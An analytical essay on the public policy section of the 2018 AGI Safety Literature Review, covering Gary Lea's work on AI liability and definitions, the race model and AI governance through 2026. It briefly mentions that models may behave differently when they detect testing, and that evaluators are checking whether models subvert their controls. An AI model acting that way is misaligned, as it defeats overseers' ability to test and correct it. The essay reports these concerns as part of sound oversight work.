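# Gary Lea and the public policy section of the 2018 AGI Safety Literature Review

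## Gary Lea's work on AI law before the review

The *AGI Safety Literature Review* surveys research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of mental tasks. Tom Everitt, Gary Lea and Marcus Hutter wrote it while working at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. Hutter had devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. Everitt was his doctoral student, and Lea's background was in law. The paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv in May 2018, and a shorter version followed in July in the survey track of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Stockholm.

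Most of the review is technical, covering how to define intelligence, when AGI might arrive, what could go wrong with it, and which designs might prevent those problems. The public policy section, the sixth of seven, takes up about three pages of the arXiv version. In it, the three authors survey other researchers' policy advice, the bodies making policy, and what governments had done by early 2018.

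The legal website Family Law lists two law degrees (LLB and LLM) and an MPhil for Lea, and describes him as an independent trade mark consultant and a researcher at ANU. Between 2010 and 2014 he consulted for a Canberra firm of trade mark attorneys and was an adjunct associate professor at the University of Canberra. The World Economic Forum's *Gary Lea* page gives his post at ANU as Visiting Researcher in Artificial Intelligence Regulation.

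That record is the only reason to connect Lea with the policy section. Neither version of the review has a statement of who wrote what, and ANU's own catalogue entry for *AGI safety literature review* (2018) lists all three authors under engineering and computer science. It is a reasonable guess that the only author with legal training wrote or led the pages on law and regulation, but those pages carry all three names. The best evidence of Lea's own views is a pair of short essays he wrote in August and September 2015 for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public.

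### Who pays when an AI system does harm

In *Who's to blame when artificial intelligence systems go wrong?*, Lea (2015) treated regulation and liability as parts of one problem. Regulation is meant to make AI systems as safe as possible, and liability rules determine whom a victim can sue if a system still does harm.

Lea's main example is a driverless tractor. Farmer A instructs it to sow one of his own fields, but it sows Farmer B's instead. Lea stipulates that the instructions were correct and that Farmer A could have taken no further precautions, such as putting radio beacons along the boundary. Farmer B sues for negligence, which requires showing that Farmer A caused foreseeable harm by failing to take reasonable care.

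Farmer A is probably not liable, because on these facts he did nothing careless. The manufacturer might be. A court would have to settle whether it owed Farmer B a duty of care and how much care that duty demanded, and for this it would look at the standards of the industry and at whether the tractor's specifications were adequate by those standards. It would also have to classify the loss. Unwanted seed in the ground might count as damage to property, or it might be pure economic loss, meaning money lost without physical damage, which common-law courts are much slower to compensate in negligence. (Lea puts trespass and nuisance aside to save space. Trespass to land needs no proof of damage, so a real Farmer B might do better with that claim.)

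So far, one company has built both the tractor and its software. Lea then asks what happens if a third party wrote the AI system, or if several developers contributed code. He leaves the question open, but having more possible defendants would make Farmer B's claim harder to prove. Farmer B, who has never seen the code, must show that a particular defendant was at fault and that this fault sent the tractor into the wrong field. If one firm supplied the positioning software, another supplied the route planner, and the manufacturer combined them, each can blame the other two, and the error may lie in how the parts interact rather than in any one of them.

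Lea worries more about software that moves away from classical algorithms. He argues that the further it moves, the more it will behave in ways its makers could not have foreseen. He imagines a fully autonomous robot, a decade or two after the tractor, accidentally injuring or killing someone under unchanged law. If the harm was not foreseeable, there is no negligence, and possibly nobody is liable.

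The gap Lea pointed to is real, though I would place it, if anywhere, in proof more than in foreseeability. Common-law courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and do not require that anyone could have predicted the exact chain of events. A company that puts a heavy autonomous machine among people can foresee that it may hit one of them, even if the company has no idea what would cause it to. The victim would probably find it harder to prove carelessness, which means naming a test or safeguard that a reasonable developer would have used and this one left out. That may be impossible when nobody can explain why the system acted as it did.

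Scholars had already discussed legal personhood for AI systems, which might let a victim sue a robot, and even criminal liability. Lea doubts that personhood would make a difference, and quotes a friend who asked whether such systems would really come with a moral conscience and "a hefty bank balance". A victim who won a judgment against a robot with no assets would collect nothing, so manufacturers and developers have to pay instead. Lea names two ways to arrange this. One is strict liability, which needs no proof of fault and which many countries already applied to defective products. The other is a no-fault scheme that pays victims from a pool funded by the AI industry.

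Lea does not choose between strict product liability and a fund, which would handle the robot case differently. Under strict product liability, the victim must still identify a defect and a producer, so having many developers remains a problem, though a smaller one. A victim could claim from a fund without identifying either, but careful firms would pay for the accidents of careless ones unless each firm's contribution depended on its safety record.

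On regulation, Lea calls rigorous safety standards and certification "absolutely essential". He also wants expert committees to advise legislatures and governments as soon as possible, because few people outside AI research understand the field. The rules would have to protect the public without stifling innovation and suit countries that import AI as well as those that build it. They would also have to allow states to recognise each other's certificates or comply with a future treaty. Although Lea does not make the connection to the tractor, published safety standards would also make negligence claims easier to decide, because a court could measure the manufacturer's care against them.

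At the start of the essay, Lea mentions the debate over AI as an existential threat. He writes that discussing regulation and liability seems tame or even pointless if Skynet, the hostile AI of the Terminator films, is going to exterminate humanity. But he cites an argument from the legal philosopher John Danaher, whose name he misspells, that prompt and thoughtful work on regulation and liability could reduce existential risk over the longer term. Lea doesn't explain how. Compensation law deters firms by making them pay after harm occurs, but after an extinction there would be no court or claimant. If early rules do reduce that risk, they will more likely do so through standards, certification and officials who have learned how AI systems fail, because these take effect before the harm.

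European law has since moved towards the first of Lea's two remedies. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes producers liable for defective products even when they are not at fault. A person injured by Lea's robot could claim under it, but Farmer B probably could not, because the Directive excludes damage to property used only for business. Producers also keep a defence for defects that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed, although member states may remove it in some cases. For systems whose behaviour surprises their own makers, that defence could bring back Lea's foreseeability problem. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims prove their claims, through disclosure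 of evidence and a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 for lack of agreement, so national law still governs negligence claims.

### A definition of AI for regulators

Lea did not need to define AI in the tractor essay, but he took up the question a few weeks later in *Why we need a legal definition of artificial intelligence* (Lea, 2015). He argued that laws and policies on AI will not work without a usable definition, whether they concern honest advertising or the status of automated weapons under the laws of war. He thought the law had to start somewhere, though he accepted that it might eventually need several definitions, as it does for "goodwill".

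Lea found "artificial" fairly easy to define. It can mean something that does not occur in nature, or does not occur there in the same form, and the second sense could include modified biological material. "Intelligence" was harder, since philosophers tie it to consciousness, thought, free will and mind. Lea recalls that in 2014 the Russian technology businessman Dmitry Volkov gathered leading philosophers on a yacht to make progress on such questions. They reached no consensus, and one of them, David Chalmers, thought they were unlikely to reach one within a century.

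A regulator cannot wait that long, so Lea starts from what regulators care about, which he takes to be the products of AI scientists and engineers and the risks those products pose to public welfare and safety. A tractor that drills seed in the wrong field does the same damage whether or not it is conscious. Lea infers from this focus on products and risks that the relevant notion of intelligence is the one most AI scientists and engineers use. He adopts Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's informal definition, on which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

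Lea liked the definition because it does not use human beings as the yardstick, and because a regulator could specify and test "ability" and "environment". The achievement of goals covers learning, planning and problem solving. Lea offers no evidence that this was the majority view. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) lists many rival definitions from AI researchers, several of which make the efficient use of limited resources part of intelligence, a requirement Legg and Hutter reject.

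Behind the informal sentence stands a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward in the light of the same history.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
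- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the agent's universal intelligence, is the sum of its expected rewards over all environments, after multiplying each by the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$.

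An environment's weight halves with every additional bit needed to describe it. One that takes 10 bits counts for 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits for about a millionth, so an agent earns most of its score in simple environments. One of Legg and Hutter's examples has two moves, up and down, and pays a reward only when the agent switches from one to the other. A program that remembers its last two moves learns to switch, so it earns more there than a program that remembers only its latest move and never learns to. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does very well in one fairly complex environment and badly everywhere else, so it scores below a crude learner that picks up simple regularities wherever it finds them.

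The weighting is a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to simplicity as a ground for the definition. A regulator would object on more practical grounds that public safety gives no reason to count performance in a simple environment for more than performance on a crowded road.

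The formula can't be used directly as a test because $K$ can't be computed. Finding a 50-bit program for an environment shows that its complexity is at most 50. Showing that it is exactly 50 would require ruling out every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and there is no general method for telling which. No computer, however fast, can therefore calculate $K$ for environments in general, or $\Upsilon$, which depends on it. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this and present the formula as a definition, not a practical test. They suggest approximating it by generating random programs that describe environments, running the agent in each, and weighting its results by the length of the program, perhaps replacing $K$ with a measure that also counts running time. Legg and Veness later built a prototype along these lines, described in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*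 (2011).

An approximation may be good enough for research, but certification has stricter requirements. The score depends on which environments the tester samples and which reference computer the tester chooses, and Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference computer can change how two agents rank against each other. Two honest laboratories could therefore rank the same two products in opposite orders, and a manufacturer that knew the sample could tune its product to it. The formula also has no cut-off, and even an agent that acts at random gets a score. Lea wanted to separate actual AI from "just another programmable box", so someone would have to choose a minimum score.

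Lea saw that the definition might not be directly usable, but he attributed this to problems with AIXI, the agent with the highest possible $\Upsilon$. He wrote that computers can only approximate AIXI because of limits of time and space, and that AIXI lacks a model of itself. The first point understates the difficulty, since AIXI would be uncomputable even with unlimited time and memory. Neither point is really a regulator's problem, because a regulator only needs to score imperfect agents and doesn't have to build the perfect one.

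Lea's second difficulty, the better of the two, is that regulators have to divide intelligence into separate abilities, such as movement and communication, to test and certify a product. This may conflict with any definition based on general intelligence. Legg and Hutter give an example in their criticism of IQ tests for machines. A computer with only special routines for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies could earn a respectable IQ and be next to useless at anything else. Regulators could not infer general intelligence from a set of separate passes, or infer from a single score for generality that a system can stop for a pedestrian.

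Lea did not raise a further mismatch between the definition and his aims. His own tractor, which does one job in one kind of place, would score near the bottom of the scale with Deep Blue, yet it is exactly the sort of product he wanted the law to cover. The definition fits AGI much better. Everitt and colleagues use it again in 2018, arguing that a more intelligent agent in this sense has more control over the parts of its environment that affect its goals, and that the less intelligent party usually loses in a conflict. Their argument gives a reason to worry about agents with very high scores, but it does not help decide which farm machines need a certificate.

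Later legal scholars doubted that the law could usefully define AI. Jonas Schuett, in *A Legal Definition of AI* (2019), argued that no existing definition meets the legal requirements, because a legal definition must let courts tell precisely whether a given system is covered. He advised lawmakers to drop the term and name the particular designs, uses or capabilities that create the risk. Casey and Lemley, in *You Might Be a Robot* (2020), went further and suggested that there may be no right definition for technologies that vary so much and change so quickly. They cite California's definition of "bot", which was so broad that it might cover an ordinary smartphone, and federal vehicle safety standards, which presumed a human driver and so risked excluding driverless cars. They advise regulating conduct instead of things wherever possible. Where the law must distinguish robots from other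 entities, they would have courts decide case by case, and where it must have a definition, they would leave it to regulators and keep it short-lived.

Lea's own tractor case supports them. Farmer B's claim depends on whether somebody was careless, and under strict liability it would depend on whether the tractor was defective. A court could answer either question without deciding whether the tractor is intelligent, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that laws will not operate without a definition. The statement holds only for rules that apply to a product because it is AI, such as a licensing scheme or a ban on false claims that a gadget contains AI.

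The EU AI Act, in force since 2024, is a law of that kind. It defines an AI system, in outline, as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The definition does not mention intelligence. Most of the duties depend on what a system is for, which is close to what Schuett recommended. In 2025 the Commission issued guidelines to help companies work out whether their software is covered. Lea's tractor would count as an AI system if it navigated using a model trained on sensor data, however low it scored on Legg and Hutter's scale.

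## The advice on AGI policy that the review surveyed in 2018

The section "Public Policy on AGI" opens with a part headed "Recommendations", in which Everitt and colleagues cover six works in less than a page, most of them in a sentence or less. Some of these summaries are fair, but one is badly misleading. Fewer of the six works concern AGI than the section's title suggests.

### Deliberate misuse

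The best known of the six is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report on how people might use AI to do harm deliberately. It drew on a workshop in Oxford the year before, and its 26 authors included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, make new ones possible, and make attacks in general better targeted and harder to trace. Their examples include phishing emails that software tailors to each victim, swarms of small drones, and faked video for propaganda.

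Brundage and colleagues' report is mostly about the misuse of AI rather than AGI, although Everitt and colleagues say it considers both. Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, and they put human-level AI outside their primary scope. They also left out accidents and races in which developers neglect safety to get ahead, two of the main worries in AGI safety research. AGI comes up briefly near the end, where they imagine very capable systems with a "just add your own goals" property. If such a system needed little expertise to run, somebody could hack it, or build another, and give it dangerous goals. This is a real problem for AGI policy, and technical work on making AI obedient doesn't solve it, because a perfectly obedient AGI would also obey a terrorist.

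The review adds only that the report gives advice to policy makers and researchers, without describing the advice. According to the report, policy makers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on, and should warn the people affected when they foresee a harmful application. The field should also borrow good practice from areas such as computer security and bring more kinds of people into the discussion.

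Brundage and colleagues present their more specific ideas as questions for further study. They ask whether researchers should assess the risks of some results before publishing them, whether companies could sell access to an AI system while keeping its technical details to themselves, and when it would be feasible to monitor the hardware, data and talent that go into AI. These ideas apply to AGI more easily than the four recommendations do. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a company might cite misuse to justify secrecy that really protects its competitive position.

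### An international body without powers, at first

Everitt and colleagues present regulation as controversial and cite one work in favour of it, a call for a global regulatory body. In the abstract of that work, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2018) call for an "international AI regulatory agency", so the summary is fair to the abstract. But the organisation they then describe, the International Artificial Intelligence Organization (IAIO), would not regulate anyone at first.

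Erdélyi and Goldsmith base this design on the distinction between hard and soft law in international law. Hard law is binding and precise, and it gives a third party, such as a court, authority to interpret and enforce it. Soft law relaxes at least one of these features. They go through six trade-offs between the two and find reasons for both in the case of AI. States would be tempted to cheat because AI shifts the balance of power between them, and cheating would be hard to detect, so there is a case for binding rules with strong enforcement. However, the technology is new, states disagree about it, and they are protective of anything that affects national security, which all favour soft law. Erdélyi and Goldsmith think a powerful organisation would suit the problem better, but that states would not agree to one yet.

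The IAIO would start as an informal grouping of states without significant permanent institutions. It would issue non-binding recommendations, guidelines and standards to help national policy makers, and might acquire binding powers later if states wanted that. Erdélyi and Goldsmith point to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, an informal arrangement that grew into the World Trade Organization. The IAIO is more accurately described as a forum that might become a regulator than as a "global regulatory body". The proposal is not specific to AGI, and most of its examples are existing or near-term uses of AI, such as driverless cars, predictive policing and autonomous weapons.

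The plan is to start early because national policies are hard to undo once made, but an organisation that can only recommend cannot stop a state from making them. It would have to persuade states in the years when they were least sure what they wanted.

In a revised paper with the same title, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) were less committed to creating a new organisation. They wrote that one was "not necessarily the best" option, and that existing groupings such as the Global Partnership on AI or the OECD's AI policy observatory might take on the role. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) proposes a much stronger body, also called the IAIO, that would come much closer to what the review's phrase suggests. It would certify whole countries for compliance with international standards, and states could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries.

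### The cost of regulation

The review contrasts this call for regulation with two works concerned with losing the benefits of AI. One is *Stifling Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Gonenc Gurkaynak, Ilay Yilmaz and Gunes Haksever, who practised law in Istanbul. They appeal to the economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea of creative destruction, in which new products make people better off by driving out old ones, and fear that rules made out of alarm would sacrifice those gains. The review's summary is fair but leaves out that the three lawyers wanted a balance between developing AI and keeping it under human control, so they were not against regulation as such.

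Their argument is weaker for AGI than for ordinary AI. Larger expected benefits make both over-cautious rules and a catastrophe more harmful, but over-cautious rules mostly delay the benefits, whereas a catastrophe could mean that nobody ever gets them.

The other work, Nota's *AGI Risk and Friendly AI Policy Solutions* (2015), is the only one of the six whose declared subject is public policy on AGI. It is dated 1 May 2015 and was posted on Overleaf, a website for writing scientific documents. The review's reference list gives no journal or publisher for it. Nota discusses possible policies and their likely outcomes, then recommends a set of them. Everitt and colleagues report only one, more public funding for safety research. They do not list the other options or compare their likely outcomes, which a reader looking for AGI policy would most want from this source.

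Government funding for safety research has a good economic case. Any developer can use a published safety method, so each has a reason to let the others pay for the research, and a government can make up the shortfall. But a developer in a hurry may not use the methods this research produces.

### Baum's case for changing what researchers want

In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017), Seth Baum, who runs a think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, considers how to motivate developers to build safer AI. He starts from the premise that the AI field concentrates on making systems more capable, with little regard for their effects on society. Because developers choose the designs, he reasons, anyone who wants safer AI has to influence their choices. They can do this through extrinsic measures, which use constraints or incentives to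 push researchers towards safe designs even if they would rather build something else, or through intrinsic measures, which make researchers want to build safe designs.

Researchers who don't care about a rule's purpose will look for ways around it, and in AI they will often find them, because they understand their systems better than any inspector. A laboratory might tune a system to pass a required test and ignore the danger the test was meant to catch. The rule could also backfire by leading staff to see safety as something outsiders impose on them, which would make them less cooperative. Baum concludes that intrinsic measures matter at least as much as extrinsic ones, partly because researchers' attitudes can decide whether the extrinsic ones work.

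In the arXiv version, Everitt and colleagues list four of his ideas for intrinsic measures:

- Social norms: researchers who openly favour safe AI form groups and hold conferences, and recruit others until concern for safety becomes normal in the field.
- Allies: car manufacturers and the military want safe AI, and researchers want the funding and research opportunities that these organisations offer.
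- Framing: talk of a winner-take-all race implies that somebody will win, so advocates should stress that a rushed race will probably produce a very unsafe AGI. They should also treat researchers as good people who sometimes do bad things, and assure them that safety does not threaten their jobs.
- Public commitments: researchers declare that they care about safety, and others remind them when they fall short. This creates cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's stated beliefs, and they may relieve it by coming to believe what they said.

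The item on allies doesn't fit well in the list of intrinsic measures, because funding is an incentive and Baum defines incentives as extrinsic. Wanting a car that brakes reliably is also different from wanting a controllable AGI. Public commitments can backfire too, since a researcher can relieve the discomfort of contradicting one by deciding that the risky project was safe all along.

The shorter conference version distorts Baum's argument more. Everitt and colleagues cut the list there, leaving two successive sentences that both report his claim that regulation may backfire. The second adds that he "instead recommends" social norms and similar measures, whereas the arXiv version said he recommends intrinsic measures either alone or combined with extrinsic ones. A reader of the conference paper would think Baum opposes regulation, when much of his point is that regulation needs willing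 researchers.

Commercial pressure is the main reason to doubt that norms would be enough. Researchers work for companies, and a company that holds back for the sake of safety can lose customers and investors to one that doesn't. In 2018, for example, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. When it dropped the promise in February 2025, two of its senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI. The employees' norm had an effect for more than six years, but Google could abandon it on its own, which it could not have done with a law. Baum could reply that laws need supporters too, and that researchers who already care about safety are the most likely to ask for rules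 that also bind their rivals.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the last of the six works, presents a small mathematical model of a race to build the first powerful AI. It shows how competition can lead to disaster even when every developer wants to avoid one. The review cites the 2016 journal version.

In the model, $n$ teams compete. Each has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

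A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, while a success is worth 1 to the winner and $1 - e$ to every other team, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high $\mu$ means skill matters more than risk-taking. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety.

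Suppose two teams with $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$ don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point wins about 50.5% of the time, but 1% of those wins now end in disaster, which cancels the gain. Deeper cuts leave it worse off. Both teams therefore stay completely safe, and the risk of disaster is zero.

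If each team knows its own capability, $x$, but not its rival's, then in equilibrium each chooses a safety level of $s = x/2$. When the rival follows this rule, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a team with capability $x$ wins with probability $x - s$. A team gains only if it wins without a disaster, so its expected payoff is $s(x - s)$, which is highest at $s = x/2$. The more capable team always wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3, and the risk of disaster is one in three.

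In the final case, both teams know both capabilities. The weaker team gets nothing if it loses, so it is willing to give up almost all its safety to win. To stay ahead, the stronger team can keep only as much safety as its lead in capability, up to a maximum of 1. Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities, the risk is 5/12, or about 42%.

The increase comes from close races. If the teams' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2, the winner runs a 25% risk when each team knows only its own capability, but a 70% risk when both know that the lead is 0.3. If they are 1.9 and 0.4, the risk falls from 5% to zero, because the leader knows it has time to be careful.

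The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these risks of disaster for this case and three others:

| Teams | Enmity $e$ | Weight of skill $\mu$ | No capability known | Only own known | All known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Everitt and colleagues summarise the result by saying that "information sharing between teams developing AGI exacerbates the risk of an AGI race". This is the least accurate of the six summaries. The model assumes a race from the start and measures the risk of disaster. The information in the model is about capability, and includes a team's knowledge of its own capability. In the first row, most of the increase in risk comes when each team learns its own capability, before any team has shared information.

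In the third row, sharing would lower the risk from 56% to 42% by moving teams from the fifth column to the last. When enmity is lower, the weaker team stops cutting its safety sooner because it still gains something if a rival succeeds, and a leader who can see this keeps more of its own precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share more about their capabilities in such situations. They also list sharing technologies and discoveries as a way to build trust and reduce enmity. Reducing enmity lowers the risk, or leaves it at zero, regardless of what the teams know. A fairer summary would be that teams that know how capable they are may take more risks than teams that don't.

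Companies that publish their test scores can hardly be completely ignorant, so in practice the choice is between the last two columns. The model doesn't settle that choice in general, and it is too simple to settle a real case because it assumes that every team has the same enmity towards every other, that all teams choose their level of safety once, and that none can negotiate.

Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams that trust each other could negotiate an agreement to take more care than they would at equilibrium. Such an agreement between companies could raise questions under antitrust law, which restricts deals among competitors. The race model suggests that regulators could treat agreements on minimum precautions differently from exchanges of figures on who is ahead. An agreement on precautions would reduce any danger if the companies kept to it, while exchanging those figures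 could increase it.

### What the survey leaves out

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy published a much broader survey, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, in 2014. Everitt and colleagues mention it in their introduction and as further reading at the end of the policy section, but do not describe its policy proposals. The proposals it considers range from doing nothing to banning AGI, and include constraining AGIs through law and economic incentives, setting up review boards for research, speeding up safety work relative to other AI research, mass surveillance, enhancing human abilities so that people can keep up, and restricting hardware. Sotala and Yampolskiy give objections to each, and generally favour regulation but are unsure what form it should take.

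Someone who read only the 2018 section would miss most of these options and might think the only choice was between regulating researchers and persuading them. The omission is partly deliberate, since the review is presented as an update to the earlier survey. Still, it is odd that its recommendations don't cover liability or the safety certification that Lea had called for in 2015.

The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, later published a far larger survey, Matthijs Maas's *Advanced AI Governance* (2023). Maas divides the literature into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies who could act and how, and work that proposes particular policies. The six works in the 2018 review would fall into different groups. The race model mainly clarifies a problem, Baum identifies ways to influence researchers, and Erdélyi and Goldsmith propose an institution. The review's heading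 for all six, "Recommendations", is misleading because few of them recommend a definite policy for AGI.

Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of safety research, covered the review in May 2018 and described it as useful, but more a list of approaches and references than an integrated whole. Later authors have mostly cited it as an overview of the technical problems, and no published work seems to discuss the policy section specifically.

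## The review's account of AI policy in 2018, compared with 2026

In the rest of the policy section, which runs a little over a page, Everitt and colleagues describe who was making AI policy in early 2018, what that policy contained, and how states were treating each other.

### Standards bodies, companies and outside evaluators

Everitt and colleagues begin by noting that governments do not make all the rules. Companies, universities and non-profit organisations advise and lobby governments, and also issue technical standards, guidelines and policies that can work much like law. The review calls this "private" regulation.

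One example of private regulation is the IEEE, a professional society for engineers, which was drafting guidelines called *Ethically Aligned Design*. ISO and IEC, which publish international technical standards, had set up a committee on AI. The Partnership on AI, a consortium that large technology companies founded in 2016, was to develop safety recommendations for its members to adopt. The review also lists the OECD, which had started a conference on "smart policy making" for AI. But the OECD's members are governments, and in 2019 they adopted a set of non-binding AI principles, so it is a better example of international soft law than of private regulation. The OECD now also runs a reporting scheme. In its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an organisation reports on itself by answering questions such as whether it learns from other organisations' incident reports and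 how it measures risk.

The ISO and IEC committee has since published a series of AI standards. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023 and covers how an organisation manages AI. To be certified, a company must assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks, keep records and correct faults, and an outside auditor checks that it does. The auditor doesn't test the company's products, so the maker of Lea's driverless tractor could be certified and still sell a tractor that sows the wrong field.

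Other standards have legal effect. Under the EU AI Act, regulators must presume that a company following an officially recognised European standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The engineers and company representatives on standards committees therefore help decide what the law requires in practice, as one would expect from the review's remarks on private regulation.

A management standard does not show whether a particular model is dangerous. Outside researchers can test for that, but until recently they often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing at that stage is too late. Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, and others depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. A model may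 also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Apollo, which does this kind of testing itself, gives the example of OpenAI's autonomous systems attacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave laptops, office space and access to internal tools to six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares these staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

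METR published two assessments of Anthropic on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold, so it was evidently willing to disagree with its host in public.

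The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much a company can still withhold. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not only the narrow categories it had described in October. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers cannot check most of the reasoning.

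OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four assessors, each with a set task:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether anyone would notice.
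- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

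NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved in advance, and it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

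The comparison with bank examiners is incomplete because an examiner works for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR is inside Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation and its main power is to publish. The arrangement is not purely private, however. Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presents its own scheme as fulfilling the same commitments.

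### Whether public policy on AGI existed

Everitt and colleagues wrote that "it could be said that public policy on AGI does not exist." They meant that governments seldom separated AGI from AI as a whole, although AGI has risks of its own. For AI in general, governments usually offered money through grants, joint funding with industry and tax concessions, and began to study ethical, legal and social questions so that they could make more detailed proposals later.

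The claim was fair in 2018. The US government had considered AGI in its 2016 report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* and concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy.

The review's fullest example is the European Union. EU bodies and their industry partners had committed over €3 billion to AI and robotics research and development, and had held two rounds of public consultation on civil liability. These facts fit the pattern, but the review contains two errors about the EU.

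The 2018 AGI Safety Literature Review describes Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as experimental regulation with new transparency requirements for algorithmic decisions. But Article 22 mainly restricts automated decisions. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that affect them legally or in a similarly serious way, such as an automatic refusal of credit. There are exceptions, including explicit consent, but even then the person can ask for a human to step in. The duties to explain the logic behind such decisions are in Articles 13 to 15. The restriction was also not very experimental, since the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive already contained a similar right.

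The review also says that the European Commission's overall framework for AI policy was still missing and would arrive no earlier than April 2018. The Commission published *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* on 25 April, almost four weeks before the arXiv paper's date. The conference version, in July, still called the framework missing. The error does little to weaken the argument, because the Commission's document had the same two parts. It called for more public and private investment, and promised ethics guidelines and a review of existing law.

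According to the review, South Korea and Japan had started large investment programmes in response to China's activities and to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in 2016. Japan was also allowing experimental regulation in some industries. The UK had begun work on a national framework for robotics and AI and was setting up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

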